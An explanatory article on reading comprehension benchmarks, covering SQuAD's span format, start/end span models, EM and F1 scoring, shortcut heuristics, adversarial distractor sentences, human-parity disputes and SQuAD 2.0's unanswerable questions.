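# Reading comprehension benchmarks beyond SQuAD: unanswerable questions, yes/no questions, multi-span answers and numerical reasoning

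## Span extraction and the SQuAD format

In reading comprehension tasks, a computer system receives a passage and a question about it and returns an answer, which a program or a person compares with a human reader's answer. Researchers were already using the task to test language understanding in the 1970s. They reasoned that questions can be about anything in a text, so correct answers to enough of them are good evidence of understanding. A benchmark is a fixed set of passages, questions and human answers used to compare systems. One of the most widely used for this task is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016.

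In SQuAD, every answer is a span, meaning an unbroken run of words in the passage. Many real questions do not fit this rule because the passage may not contain an answer, or the answer may be yes or no, a list, or a number that the reader has to work out. Later benchmarks test these cases, and most are easiest to understand as SQuAD with one of its rules removed.

### How the dataset came about

Before SQuAD, reading comprehension datasets were either high-quality or large. MCTest, from 2013, had 660 stories written by crowdworkers, each with four multiple-choice questions, and the resulting 2,640 questions were too few to train a modern statistical model. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset had 1.4 million questions, but a program had made them by blanking out names in news summaries, and filling in a blank is not quite the same as answering a question. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built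 *SQuAD* to combine large size with questions written by people.

SQuAD uses 536 articles drawn at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page. Removing images, tables and paragraphs shorter than 500 characters left 23,215 paragraphs. Crowdworkers in the United States and Canada, paid $9 an hour, had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions. For each question, they highlighted the shortest stretch of the paragraph that answered it. The instructions encouraged hard questions in the workers' own words, and the interface blocked copying and pasting from the paragraph. The workers wrote 107,785 questions, between four and five per paragraph.

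The researchers collected at least two more answers to each development and test question from other workers, who saw the paragraph and the question but not the first worker's answer. For 2.6% of the questions, at least one of these workers found nothing in the paragraph to mark. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) reports that SQuAD 1.1 has 87,599 training questions, 10,570 development questions and 9,533 test questions. Stanford keeps the test questions private and runs the systems that developers submit.

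SQuAD's answers vary in type, though each must be a span of the passage. About a fifth are dates or other numbers, a third are names, and nearly another third are common noun phrases such as "property damage". The rest are adjectives, verb phrases, clauses and other spans. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues examined 192 questions by hand and found that 64% differed in grammar from the sentence containing the answer, but only 14% required the reader to combine several sentences. So answering most SQuAD questions means matching the question to one differently worded sentence and finding the answer there.

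The span rule also made scoring easy to automate. One SQuAD question asks what causes precipitation to fall, and the paragraph says that precipitation "falls under gravity". If systems could answer freely, "gravity", "the Earth's pull" and "its own weight" would all deserve credit, and somebody would have to read each answer. A system that can only copy from the passage has much less room to vary its wording, so a short program can score thousands of questions by comparing the system's answers with human ones. Multiple-choice tests are just as easy to score, but somebody has to write the wrong options, and the system chooses among only a handful, whereas a 120-word paragraph contains 120 × 121 / 2 = 7,260 different spans.

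### Pointing at a start and an end

A system can learn where answers start and where they end, and combine the two, instead of learning a separate judgement for each of those 7,260 spans. *A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions* (Segal, Efrat and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard version of this design, which follows *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). BERT is a language model that Google trained on a large amount of text before anyone trained it on questions.

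The model takes the question and the passage as one sequence. It acts as an encoder, turning each word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. Because the encoder processes the whole sequence at once, the vector for a word in the passage depends on the question and on the words on both sides of it. Tᵢ is the vector for word i.

Two small output layers then score every word. In BERT the first layer is a single vector S, and its dot product with Tᵢ is the score for word i as the start of the answer. A second vector, E, does the same job for the end. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

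P_start(i) = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S · Tⱼ)

P_end(i) = exp(E · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(E · Tⱼ)

The system returns the pair of positions (s, e), with s ≤ e, that maximizes P_start(s) × P_end(e). Devlin and colleagues instead add the two raw scores, S · Tₛ + E · Tₑ. This picks the same span because the two softmax denominators are the same for every pair in a passage.

Suppose the question is "What city is the capital of Victoria?" and the passage is one short sentence, "The state capital Melbourne outgrew Ballarat." The probabilities here are invented:

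| | The | state | capital | Melbourne | outgrew | Ballarat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| End | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The most likely start is "Ballarat" and the most likely end is "Melbourne". Their product, 0.24, is the highest in the table, but "Ballarat" comes after "Melbourne" in the passage. This can happen because the two layers work independently, which is why s must come no later than e. Of the remaining pairs, "Ballarat" alone gets 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 and "Melbourne" alone gets 0.22 × 0.60 = 0.132. The span from "state" to "Melbourne" gets 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21, so the system answers "state capital Melbourne".

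The training penalty for each question is −log P_start(s) − log P_end(e), where s and e are the start and end of the span that the crowdworker highlighted. If the worker highlighted only "Melbourne", the penalty in the example is −ln 0.22 − ln 0.60, or about 2.0. It would fall to zero if both layers gave that word a probability of 1. Training adjusts S, E and the encoder to reduce this penalty over the whole training set. S and E are the only parts added to BERT for the task, and Devlin and colleagues report that half an hour of training on one of Google's specialised processors was enough for an F1 of 91.0 on the development questions.

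### Exact match and F1

An answer like "state capital Melbourne" scores zero on one of SQuAD's two metrics and half marks on the other. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, has a copy of the official scoring script. The script first cleans up both the system's answer and the human annotator's reference answer by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation, the words "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces.

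Exact match, or EM, is then 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 if they are not. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the words in the reference answer that also occur in the system's answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

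If the reference answer is "Melbourne" and the system answers "state capital Melbourne", one of the system's three words matches, so precision is 1/3. The system found the only word in the reference answer, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 1/3 × 1 / (4/3) = 0.5, while EM is 0. Word order has no effect on F1, and a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both answers.

When a question has several reference answers, the script compares the system's answer with each and keeps the best score. It then averages the scores over all questions and multiplies by 100. Keeping the best score matters because annotators often agree on the fact but differ on where the answer starts or ends. In the development data on *Victoria (Australia)*, one question asks which party is strongest in Melbourne's working-class suburbs. Two workers marked "Australian Labor Party" and one marked "Labor". A system that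 answers "Labor" gets full marks, but would get an F1 of 0.5 and an EM of 0 without the third worker's answer. The same rule can also reward a mistake. Another question asks how many tonnes of tomatoes Victoria produces. Two workers marked 270,000 and one marked 121,200, which is the figure for pears, so a system that confuses the two crops scores 100% on that question.

People disagree about where an answer starts and ends, which also keeps human scores below 100. To measure human performance, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues treated one worker's answer as a system's output and scored it against the other workers' answers. They got 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the first release. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset* (Rajpurkar, 2017) reports human scores of 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1 for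 version 1.1. These are probably too low because they depend on one hurried worker per question, whose answer is compared with one fewer reference answer than a system's is.

The first systems scored far below humans. The 2016 paper's own model, a logistic regression over hand-designed features, reached 51.0 F1. It chose a sentence containing the answer 79.3% of the time but got an exact match on only 40.4% of the test questions, so most of its errors came from misjudging where the answer began or ended. In 2018 an ensemble of BERT models scored 87.4 EM and 93.2 F1, above the human figures on both metrics. The best entry on Stanford's leaderboard, from July 2021, has 90.6 EM and 95.7 F1. Such scores are partly due to shortcuts, which are regularities in the data that let models answer correctly without much reading.

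### Four assumptions of the format

SQuAD makes four assumptions, any of which an ordinary question can violate: that an answer exists, that it is a single span, that it appears word for word in the passage, and that the person who wrote the question was looking at the passage at the time.

SQuAD 2.0, the next version of the dataset, added questions that the passage doesn't answer. For example, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang pair the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" with a passage that mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales but never names it. A plain span model must still return an answer, and "Bald Eagle Protection Act", which appears a few words later, is a plausible wrong choice.

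A single span cannot properly answer "Who was able to receive over 50% of the vote?", a question Segal and colleagues take from a later benchmark. The passage describes several elections in one American county, where both Barack Obama and George W. Bush passed 50%. Their names appear in different sentences, so a single span containing both would also include all the text between them.

The SQuAD passage on Victorian politics gives Victoria 37 seats in the House of Representatives and 12 in the Senate. A person can easily add these to answer "How many seats does Victoria have in the two houses of the federal parliament together?", but a system that can only copy text from the passage cannot, because 49 does not appear in it. Yes/no questions pose the same problem, since a passage that answers one rarely contains the word "yes" or "no" as the answer.

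The last assumption, which is harder to see, is that the person asking the question has already seen the passage. One SQuAD question on Victoria's history is "When was Victoria first settled?", and the answer is 1803. The worker who wrote it had the paragraph on the screen and chose words that fit one date in it. Someone who types "when did victoria start" into a search engine has no such paragraph, and could mean the first settlement in 1803, the separate colony in 1851 or self-government in 1855, all of which are in the same passage.

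This fourth assumption does a lot to keep the other three true, because a worker who must highlight one stretch of text to finish the task will ask questions that one stretch of text can answer. NewsQA, a dataset from 2017, used a looser procedure. Its question writers saw only a summary of a news article, and 9.5% of their questions had no answer in the full text. The final dataset excludes those questions.

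### Taking the test by generating text

A present-day language model, like those behind chatbots, takes the same test without start and end layers. The evaluator puts the passage, the question and some instructions into a prompt, and the model writes its answer one piece of text at a time, based on the prompt and what it has written so far. The scoring program compares the answer with the reference answers as before. Three of the four assumptions no longer limit what the system can express, because the model can write a list, "yes", "49", or "the passage does not give the name".

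The model can also write a correct answer that no annotator would have highlighted. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested eight openly available models from 2023 and 2024 on four later benchmarks that use EM and F1. They asked the models to reason step by step before answering and gave them no worked examples. When the reference answer was a bare number, the models often added a unit, for instance "38 years" instead of "38". That answer has an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.67, although it is correct. This is one of several ways string matching misjudges generated text. An evaluator can tell the model to copy the shortest possible phrase from the passage, but the model may not comply, whereas a span model can only select text from the passage.

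## What a high SQuAD score does not show

Several systems have scored above the human workers on SQuAD 1.1, with the best leaderboard entry 8.3 points ahead on exact match. These scores do not show that the systems read at least as well as people, because experiments from 2017 and 2018 suggest that a system can use shortcuts to answer many SQuAD questions without understanding the passage. A different kind of test is needed to tell whether a high-scoring system reads well or poorly.

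### Matching words and answer types

One shortcut is to look for a phrase of the right type near words from the question. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, give the example "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage says that building went on in many palaces and churches, then lists some of the best examples with dates in brackets, ending with "St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)". A careful reader connects those dates with the earlier remark about building, but a program can get the answer by matching "when" to a date and choosing the one closest to the church's name.

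Weissenborn and colleagues built two systems around this heuristic. The simpler one adds two scores for every span of up to ten words. One score measures how well the span fits the type of answer indicated by words such as "who" or "what year" in the question. The other measures how many words from the question occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side of the span. This system got 56.2 F1 on the development questions, compared with 51.0 for SQuAD's original logistic regression model.

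Their second system, FastQA, uses a recurrent neural network, which processes words in order and carries information from one to the next. A basic version scored 58.2 F1. When the researchers marked each passage word with a 1 if it also occurred in the question and a 0 otherwise, the score rose to 71.8. With a few more additions, FastQA reached 77.1 F1 on the test questions, compared with 77.9 for the best other single system on the leaderboard in December 2016.

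The researchers also examined FastQA's answers by hand. The heuristic accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 mistakes. The mistakes are better evidence that FastQA relied on the heuristic, since a system that understood the passage would also tend to answer "when" with a date near the relevant words. For example, FastQA wrongly answered the question "What religion did the Yuan discourage, to support Buddhism?" The passage says that Buddhism, especially Tibetan Buddhism, flourished while Taoism suffered persecution. FastQA took its answer from the phrase "Tibetan Buddhism", which names a religion and is close to the question's words, but Buddhism is the religion the Yuan supported.

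Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, measured how much of SQuAD can be answered with such heuristics. They used BiDAF, a neural span model that scored 77.2 F1 on the development questions, and cut each question down to its opening words. BiDAF got 44.6 F1 from the first four words, 25.0 from the first two and 14.9 from the first alone. With two words, it scored an F1 of at least 0.5 out of 1 on 22.4% of the questions. One question asks when hackers got into Sony's e-mail, and the word "When" is enough to answer it because the passage, on the film *Spectre*, contains only one date.

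They then ranked the sentences of each passage by how many words they shared with the question, ignoring common words and word endings. The top sentence contained the answer for 76.3% of the questions. Passages have 5.2 sentences on average, so a randomly chosen sentence would contain it about a fifth of the time. BiDAF scored 80.6 F1 on the questions whose top sentence contained the answer and 66.4 on the rest. When the researchers deleted everything except the top sentence, its score on the first group rose slightly, to 82.8.

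Word overlap can find the sentence that contains the answer for three quarters of SQuAD questions, though the system still has to choose a span within it. A good reader would look in the same sentence. But these questions cannot test whether a system can look past the most similar sentence when the answer is elsewhere.

For only 15.7% of the questions, BiDAF scored zero when given just the first two words of the question and the answer was outside the passage sentence most similar to the question. BiDAF's F1 on this hard subset was 45.2. Some of the drop is due to the selection method, because the researchers used BiDAF's failures to choose the questions. They also labelled 30 questions from the hard subset and 30 from the remaining, easy questions by hand. Among the valid ones, matching words was enough to answer 59% of the easy questions and 22% of the hard ones, while 48% of the hard ones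 required background knowledge. These percentages come from only 22 easy and 23 hard questions.

### Why systems can skip the check

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang trace the problem partly to the guarantee that every SQuAD question has an answer in its passage. A system can pick the span that seems most related to the question without checking that the passage supports it as an answer.

A span model's start and end layers use softmax to turn the words' scores into probabilities. Only the differences between the scores matter, so if every score fell by ten points, the probabilities would stay the same. Training therefore teaches the model to rank the correct span above the other spans in its passage, but not what score a span should get when none of them is correct, because every training question has an answer in its passage. SQuAD 2.0 was a response to this gap.

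Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) observe in *Natural Questions* that the workers who wrote SQuAD's questions often borrowed part of the paragraph, despite instructions not to. The borrowed words add to the problem by pointing to the sentence with the answer.

### Hiding the question or the passage

One way to test whether a benchmark requires reading is to remove the information in either the question or the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, did this with QANet, then one of the best SQuAD systems. For the passage-only test, they kept each passage and its answer but assigned questions at random. For the question-only test, they kept the real questions but replaced the passages with random words. They scattered the answers to all the relevant questions among these words, so the correct span was still present.

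| What QANet received | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and passage | 70.7 | 79.1 |
| Passage only | 10.9 | 14.8 |
| Question only | 0.6 | 4.0 |

These results count in SQuAD's favour, because other datasets did much worse on the same test. On the Children's Book Test questions that ask for a missing verb, a system got 52.5% right with the full input and 55.7% without the passage. Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed" by comparison.

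However, their test cannot detect the shortcut that Weissenborn and colleagues describe. A system that only matches the question's words against the passage needs both, so it will fail when either is missing. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows more generally, using artificial and real datasets, that a model given only part of the input can fail even when the full input contains trivial patterns.

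The opposite mistake is to assume that every system trained on data with a shortcut uses it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that a model trained on partial input differs from one trained on the full input. The partial-input model's success is evidence about the dataset, but the full-input model may work quite differently.

Models can read more carefully than their benchmark requires in at least one related task, natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) starts with examples that a model could label correctly without seeing the context. The researchers edited the context so that a different label became correct. Models trained on the full input could use the edited context, even though their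 training data contained the shortcut. The same might be true of SQuAD systems, but finding out requires testing the systems themselves.

### Adding a misleading sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested systems on SQuAD passages that ended with an extra sentence that looked relevant to the question but did not change the correct answer. A system that checks what each sentence says should ignore the addition.

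One of their passages says that Peyton Manning, at 39, was the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl. The previous record holder was John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", and an ensemble of BiDAF models correctly answered "John Elway". The procedure for making a distractor, called AddSent, has four steps:

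1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here 38 became 37 and Super Bowl XXXIII became Champ Bowl XXXIV.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. For a person, this is always "Jeff Dean".
3. It combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules.
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and other workers reject any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.

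Adding the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." to the end of the passage changed the BiDAF ensemble's answer to "Jeff Dean".

The added sentence has the wrong number and the wrong game, and it doesn't give anyone's age. Counting identical words would not have led to this mistake, because the sentence about Elway shares "38", "Super", "Bowl" and "XXXIII" with the question, while the added sentence shares only "quarterback" and "Bowl". The system more likely treated 37 and XXXIV as near matches for 38 and XXXIII. AddSent chooses replacement names and numbers whose word vectors are close to those of the originals. The added sentence also puts a person's name right beside "quarterback".

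Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems on 1,000 development questions. For each system and question, their AddSent method tested up to five approved sentences by adding each to the passage, then kept the one that produced the worst answer. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four systems they studied most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers were spans from the added sentence.

When people did the same task, the F1 of a majority vote of three workers fell from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of that drop comes from scoring each question by the worst of up to five results, because people occasionally make mistakes on any question. In a fairer comparison, which added one approved sentence chosen at random, humans lost 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems lost 29 on average, ending at 46.6.

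The questions that systems still got right also suggest word matching. The question shared a run of four words with the original passage in 41.5% of cases where the BiDAF ensemble kept its correct answer, and in 21.0% of cases where it switched to a wrong one. This is stronger evidence than the heuristics alone because it concerns what the systems did, not just what the data made possible.

Jia and Liang also tried ten-word strings of gibberish, which a program adjusted word by word to reduce a system's score. The strings lowered the average F1 of four systems to 6.7. This result shows how badly a system can fail against an opponent that can query it many times, but ordinary passages don't contain such strings.

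### Training on the distractors

One reply is that the systems had never seen such sentences and could learn to handle them. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang acknowledge that models trained on similar examples are not easily fooled by AddSent. In the original experiment, Jia and Liang generated a distractor for each training example, without human corrections, and trained BiDAF on the altered and normal examples together. Its F1 rose from 34.8 to 70.4 on AddSent questions and fell by less than a point on unaltered ones.

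Jia and Liang then tested the retrained model on slightly different distractors. They put the distractor sentence at the beginning of the passage instead of the end and used other fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" for a person. The retrained model scored 39.2 F1, compared with 34.3 for a model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid the usual fake answers, so most of its improvement on the original distractors came from another shortcut.

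This result covers one model and one rather uniform set of distractors. Other researchers later made a more varied set, AddSent-Diverse, which *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes as a way to stop models from learning superficial clues. A good score on distractors is more convincing when the system has not trained on distractors made the same way.

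### The dispute over human parity

The claim that systems have overtaken people on SQuAD 1.1 also depends on how well the human score measures human ability. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) argue that the comparison is unfair to humans. The official score relies on a single worker per question. The instructions advised workers to spend about 24 seconds on each question, and low pay may have reduced their performance further. Systems can also exploit chance regularities shared by the training and test questions, which human readers cannot.

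Pooling several people's answers raises the human score. In Jia and Liang's study, the majority vote of three workers got 92.6 F1 on unaltered questions, while the official human score is 91.2. Against 92.6, the 2018 BERT ensemble's lead shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.6, though the two scores come from different sets of questions. The effect can be much larger when questions are more ambiguous. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google searches, Kwiatkowski and colleagues report a short-answer F1 of 57.5 for a single annotator and 75.7 for the combined answers of twenty.

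They also point out that a system can beat a single annotator by learning which answer most annotators would give. On SQuAD, this probably includes learning where people tend to begin and end a span. Differences over these boundaries caused most of the human mismatches in the study by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues. So part of the system's lead, which is 8.3 points on exact match and 4.5 on F1, may come from learning annotators' habits.

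A better human baseline would weaken the claim that systems read SQuAD passages better than people do. It would not affect the evidence from distractors, which concerns how the systems find their answers.

### Newer language models

The systems that Jia and Liang tested are long out of date, but distracting text also lowers the accuracy of some recent language models. The closest modern parallel to AddSent is *EXCISE* (2026), which adds sentences to multiple-choice medical questions to promote a particular wrong option. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered questions, and neither found one where the added sentence changed the correct option. The sentences still lowered the accuracy of two openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and sentences chosen for their strength lowered it more than randomly chosen ones.

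*Sieve and Sage* (2026) tests language models on questions accompanied by misleading passages. It concludes that the models, much like SQuAD systems, tend to rely on word overlap and on information memorized in training, and often miss a negation that changes the meaning of a passage. In *Breaking Focus*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find coherent but irrelevant additions that make models fail on questions they otherwise answer correctly. Like AddSent, this search finds failures but does not show how common they are in ordinary text.

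Text can also interfere without resembling the question. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful." in front lowered the raw score of "Berlin" by 1.1, whereas "The capital of France is Paris." raised it by 1.8. Word matching cannot explain this, since only the unrelated sentence lowered the score.

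The researchers traced part of the effect to a small number of attention heads, the components that pass information between words. When they blocked about ten heads per model from using the irrelevant text, the models recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks. In these tasks the models answer from memory, so the result does not show how they weigh competing sentences in a passage. The five models in the main analysis date from 2019 to 2024 and have at most about 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and may be harder to distract.

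## Questions the passage does not answer

A question is unanswerable when its passage does not support an answer, even if another passage does. The survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) points out that a passage covers limited knowledge, so some questions are bound to fall outside it.

### Why an answer may be missing

In the simplest case, the passage leaves out the information needed to answer the question. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, gives the example "What is the record high in January?" for an article about temperature extremes. The article could easily have included the figure, and another article might include it.

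A question may instead have a false presupposition, meaning that it assumes something untrue. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) discusses the Google search "what harry potter movie came out in 2008". None did, because the studio moved the sixth film from 2008 to 2009. Finding a better passage would not help, and the most useful reply would correct the mistake.

Some questions are too ambiguous to answer. One search in Asai and Choi's sample, "where is turkey commodity largely produced in our country", does not identify the country. The searcher could fix this by naming the country.

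There are also questions that nobody can answer, such as those on which scientists have reached no consensus. These are easy to confuse with questions that no available text answers. For example, one Bengali question asks who the father of the Bangladeshi scientist Abdus Sattar Khan was. Khan's family presumably knows, but Asai and Choi's annotator could not find a document that names his father.

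In all four cases, the correct response in SQuAD 2.0 is to abstain, meaning to report that the passage holds no answer. A good score therefore does not show that a system can tell a missing fact from a mistaken question.

SQuAD 2.0 includes a question about the name of the 1937 whaling treaty, which the passage does not give. A language model may well have learned the name, the International Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling, in training. The question is still unanswerable by the definition, and a system that gives the correct name scores zero.

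Requiring a system to answer only from the passage makes more sense as a test of reading than as a rule for a service meant to inform people about whales. A system that answers from memory has not shown that it can read the passage, and it might also rely on its memory when that memory is wrong. But the evaluator has to tell the system about the rule. Otherwise, a model that names the treaty from memory has made no mistake.

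### Earlier unanswerable questions

Before SQuAD 2.0, NewsQA's question writers had accidentally produced some questions that their passages did not answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang found that some of these questions did have answers and that others asked for a summary, which no span could provide.

Other researchers produced unanswerable questions automatically. Clark and Gardner (2017) paired existing SQuAD questions with other paragraphs from the same article. They chose these paragraphs by TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives more weight to rare words. But the new paragraph may have little to do with the question, or may contain the answer in different words.

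A second method uses the first step of Jia and Liang's program for making distractor sentences, which swaps words in an answerable question to make it unanswerable. For instance, the passage on John Elway does not answer a question about a quarterback who was 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. The swaps follow fixed rules, so the questions do not vary much.

Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted unanswerable questions to be relevant to the paragraph, because a system could otherwise reject them by counting shared words. They also wanted the paragraph to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. If a question asks which company began in 1992 and the paragraph mentions no company, a system can abstain without reading further. In an earlier dataset by Levy and colleagues (2017), 65% of the unanswerable questions had no plausible answer.

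### How crowdworkers wrote the new questions

Each crowdworker received a whole article from SQuAD 1.1 and wrote up to five unanswerable questions per paragraph. For every question, the worker also highlighted a plausible wrong answer. Workers had seven minutes for each paragraph and earned $10.50 an hour.

The workers could see the original SQuAD questions for the paragraph, which encouraged them to write similar ones. The tutorial took the question "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" and replaced the programme with "the local government", which the paragraph mentions but does not quote on the subject. The programme's definition became the plausible wrong answer.

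To reduce noise, the researchers dropped the work of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer questions on an article, since people who misunderstood the task tended to give up early. That left 53,775 unanswerable questions, which the researchers combined with SQuAD's answerable ones:

| | All questions | Unanswerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 130,319 | 43,498 | 33% |
| Development | 11,873 | 5,945 | 50% |
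| Test | 8,862 | 4,332 | 49% |

Unanswerable questions make up a smaller share of the training set than of the development and test sets because only 285 of the 442 training articles have any, whereas the researchers removed articles without them from the other two sets. This difference matters when a system has to decide how readily to abstain.

The researchers sorted 100 unanswerable development questions by hand:

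| Type | Share | What the passage contains | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 9% | Several hospital pharmacies outsource high-risk preparations | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" |
| Antonym | 20% | The extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforests spread | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" |
| Entity swap | 21% | A sea level projection from the Third Assessment Report | "What was the projection of sea level increases in the fourth assessment report?" |
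| Mutual exclusion | 15% | BSkyB waived a charge for customers with at least two premium channels | "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville, then came back and held it until the war ended | "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" |
| Other missing information | 24% | A 2011 study blamed the Black Death on a variant of *Y. pestis* | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" |
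| Answerable after all | 7% | | |

Questions of the first three types, which make up half of the sample, usually resemble ones that the passage answers, except for a negation, an antonym or a different name, number or date.

Yatskar used different categories to sort another 230 of the development questions that SQuAD 2.0 labels unanswerable. False premises and what he calls entity salad, which is nonsense made of names from the passage or invented ones, each accounted for 21.3%. Only 16.1% asked for information that the passage might plausibly have contained. In QuAC, a dataset of conversations in which the person asking cannot see the passage, the figure was 71.2%. Yatskar notes that people would be unlikely to ask some SQuAD 2.0 questions without knowing a good deal about the passage.

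He also found that 10.9% of the questions were answerable, compared with 7% in the original sample. A perfect reader would answer them and score zero on each. Since half of the development questions carry the no-answer label, these labeling errors alone would limit a perfect reader to an EM between 94.5 and 96.5. Both samples are small, so the true limit could lie somewhat outside that range.

### The first results

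On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0, for both EM and F1. On an answerable question, abstaining scores 0. A system that always abstains is thus right on 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions:

4,332 / 8,862 = 0.489

On the SQuAD 2.0 test set, a system that abstains on every question scores 48.9 on both exact match and F1. A system that never abstains would do worse, even if it matched the 85.8 F1 of a strong SQuAD 1.1 model on the answerable questions. Those make up 51.1% of the test set, so its overall F1 would be only about 0.511 × 85.8 = 43.9.

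Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three span models that also estimated the probability that a question had no answer. The best, DocQA with ELMo, scored 66.3 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, which was 23.2 points below the human score of 89.5 and closer to the score for always abstaining. On SQuAD 1.1, the same design had come within 5.4 points of the human score.

This human score is also more reliable than the one for SQuAD 1.1, because the researchers collected 4.8 answers per question on average and took the majority vote.

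The plausible wrong answers worked as intended. When the three systems answered an unanswerable question in the development set, 49% to 55% of their answers exactly matched the span that the question's writer had highlighted, compared with 46% for people.

The researchers then checked whether paying people to write the questions was worthwhile. They trained and tested the same systems on automatically generated unanswerable questions, keeping the articles and the answerable test questions the same. The human-written questions were clearly harder for these systems, with a best F1 of 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, compared with 83.0 using Clark and Gardner's method and 89.6 using Jia and Liang's rules. The high score on the rule-based questions may mean that the models learned to recognize the program's edits, much as BiDAF learned where distractor sentences usually appeared.

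### Are the questions too artificial?

Kwiatkowski and colleagues object that systems can identify questions written to be unanswerable "with little reasoning". They contrast this with deciding whether a paragraph contains all the evidence needed to answer a real question. They make this point while reviewing earlier datasets and do not test it.

If the wording gave these questions away, a system could spot them without the passage. Asai and Choi trained a BERT classifier to predict answerability from the question alone, on SQuAD 2.0 and on Natural Questions. They compared it with strong systems that also had the text:

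| Accuracy at predicting answerability | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common label | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| Question only | 63.0% | 72.7% |
| Question and text | 94.1% | 82.5% |

The question-only classifier beat guessing by 13.0 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 13.8 on Natural Questions. The wording of the crowdworkers' questions therefore revealed no more about whether they were answerable than the wording of real searches did. Some real searches are so vague that a system can reject them without reading the passage.

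The last row is better evidence for the objection, since a system with the passage was almost always correct about whether to abstain on SQuAD 2.0. The comparison with Natural Questions is not entirely fair, however, because the system there had to search a whole Wikipedia page, and human annotators often disagree about whether such a page answers the question. High accuracy also does not show how little reasoning a system used.

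Judging by the hand-sorted sample, a system might handle about half of the questions by finding the most similar sentence in the passage and looking for a word that conflicts with the question. This check is fairly shallow, though it is more than SQuAD 1.1 required. It would work less well on questions like "Who discovered Y. pestis?", where nothing in the passage contradicts the question.

A system that relied on clashing words should do badly when the passage just leaves out the answer. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested this with very easy questions about events. Given only the sentence "John was born in New York", a system should abstain on both "Where did John marry?" and "When was John born?" The first is harder because the sentence mentions a place that could be mistaken for the answer, whereas it mentions no time.

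The researchers trained a large BERT model on SQuAD 2.0. It abstained on 78.4% of the unanswerable questions in the SQuAD 2.0 development set but on only 20.8% of the new questions with a tempting answer. The rate was slightly higher, at 28.5%, when the sentence contained nothing of the right type. SQuAD 2.0's design may have contributed to that last result. Its writers always had to supply a plausible answer, so few training questions lacked one.

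Training the model first on MNLI helped a great deal. MNLI is a large set of sentence pairs that people labelled according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. After this training, the model abstained on 46.4% of the questions with a tempting answer and 75.6% of those without one. When the researchers merged the "leaves it open" label with "implies", the figures were only 26.0% and 47.2%. So the model seems to have lacked practice with statements that a text neither supports nor contradicts.

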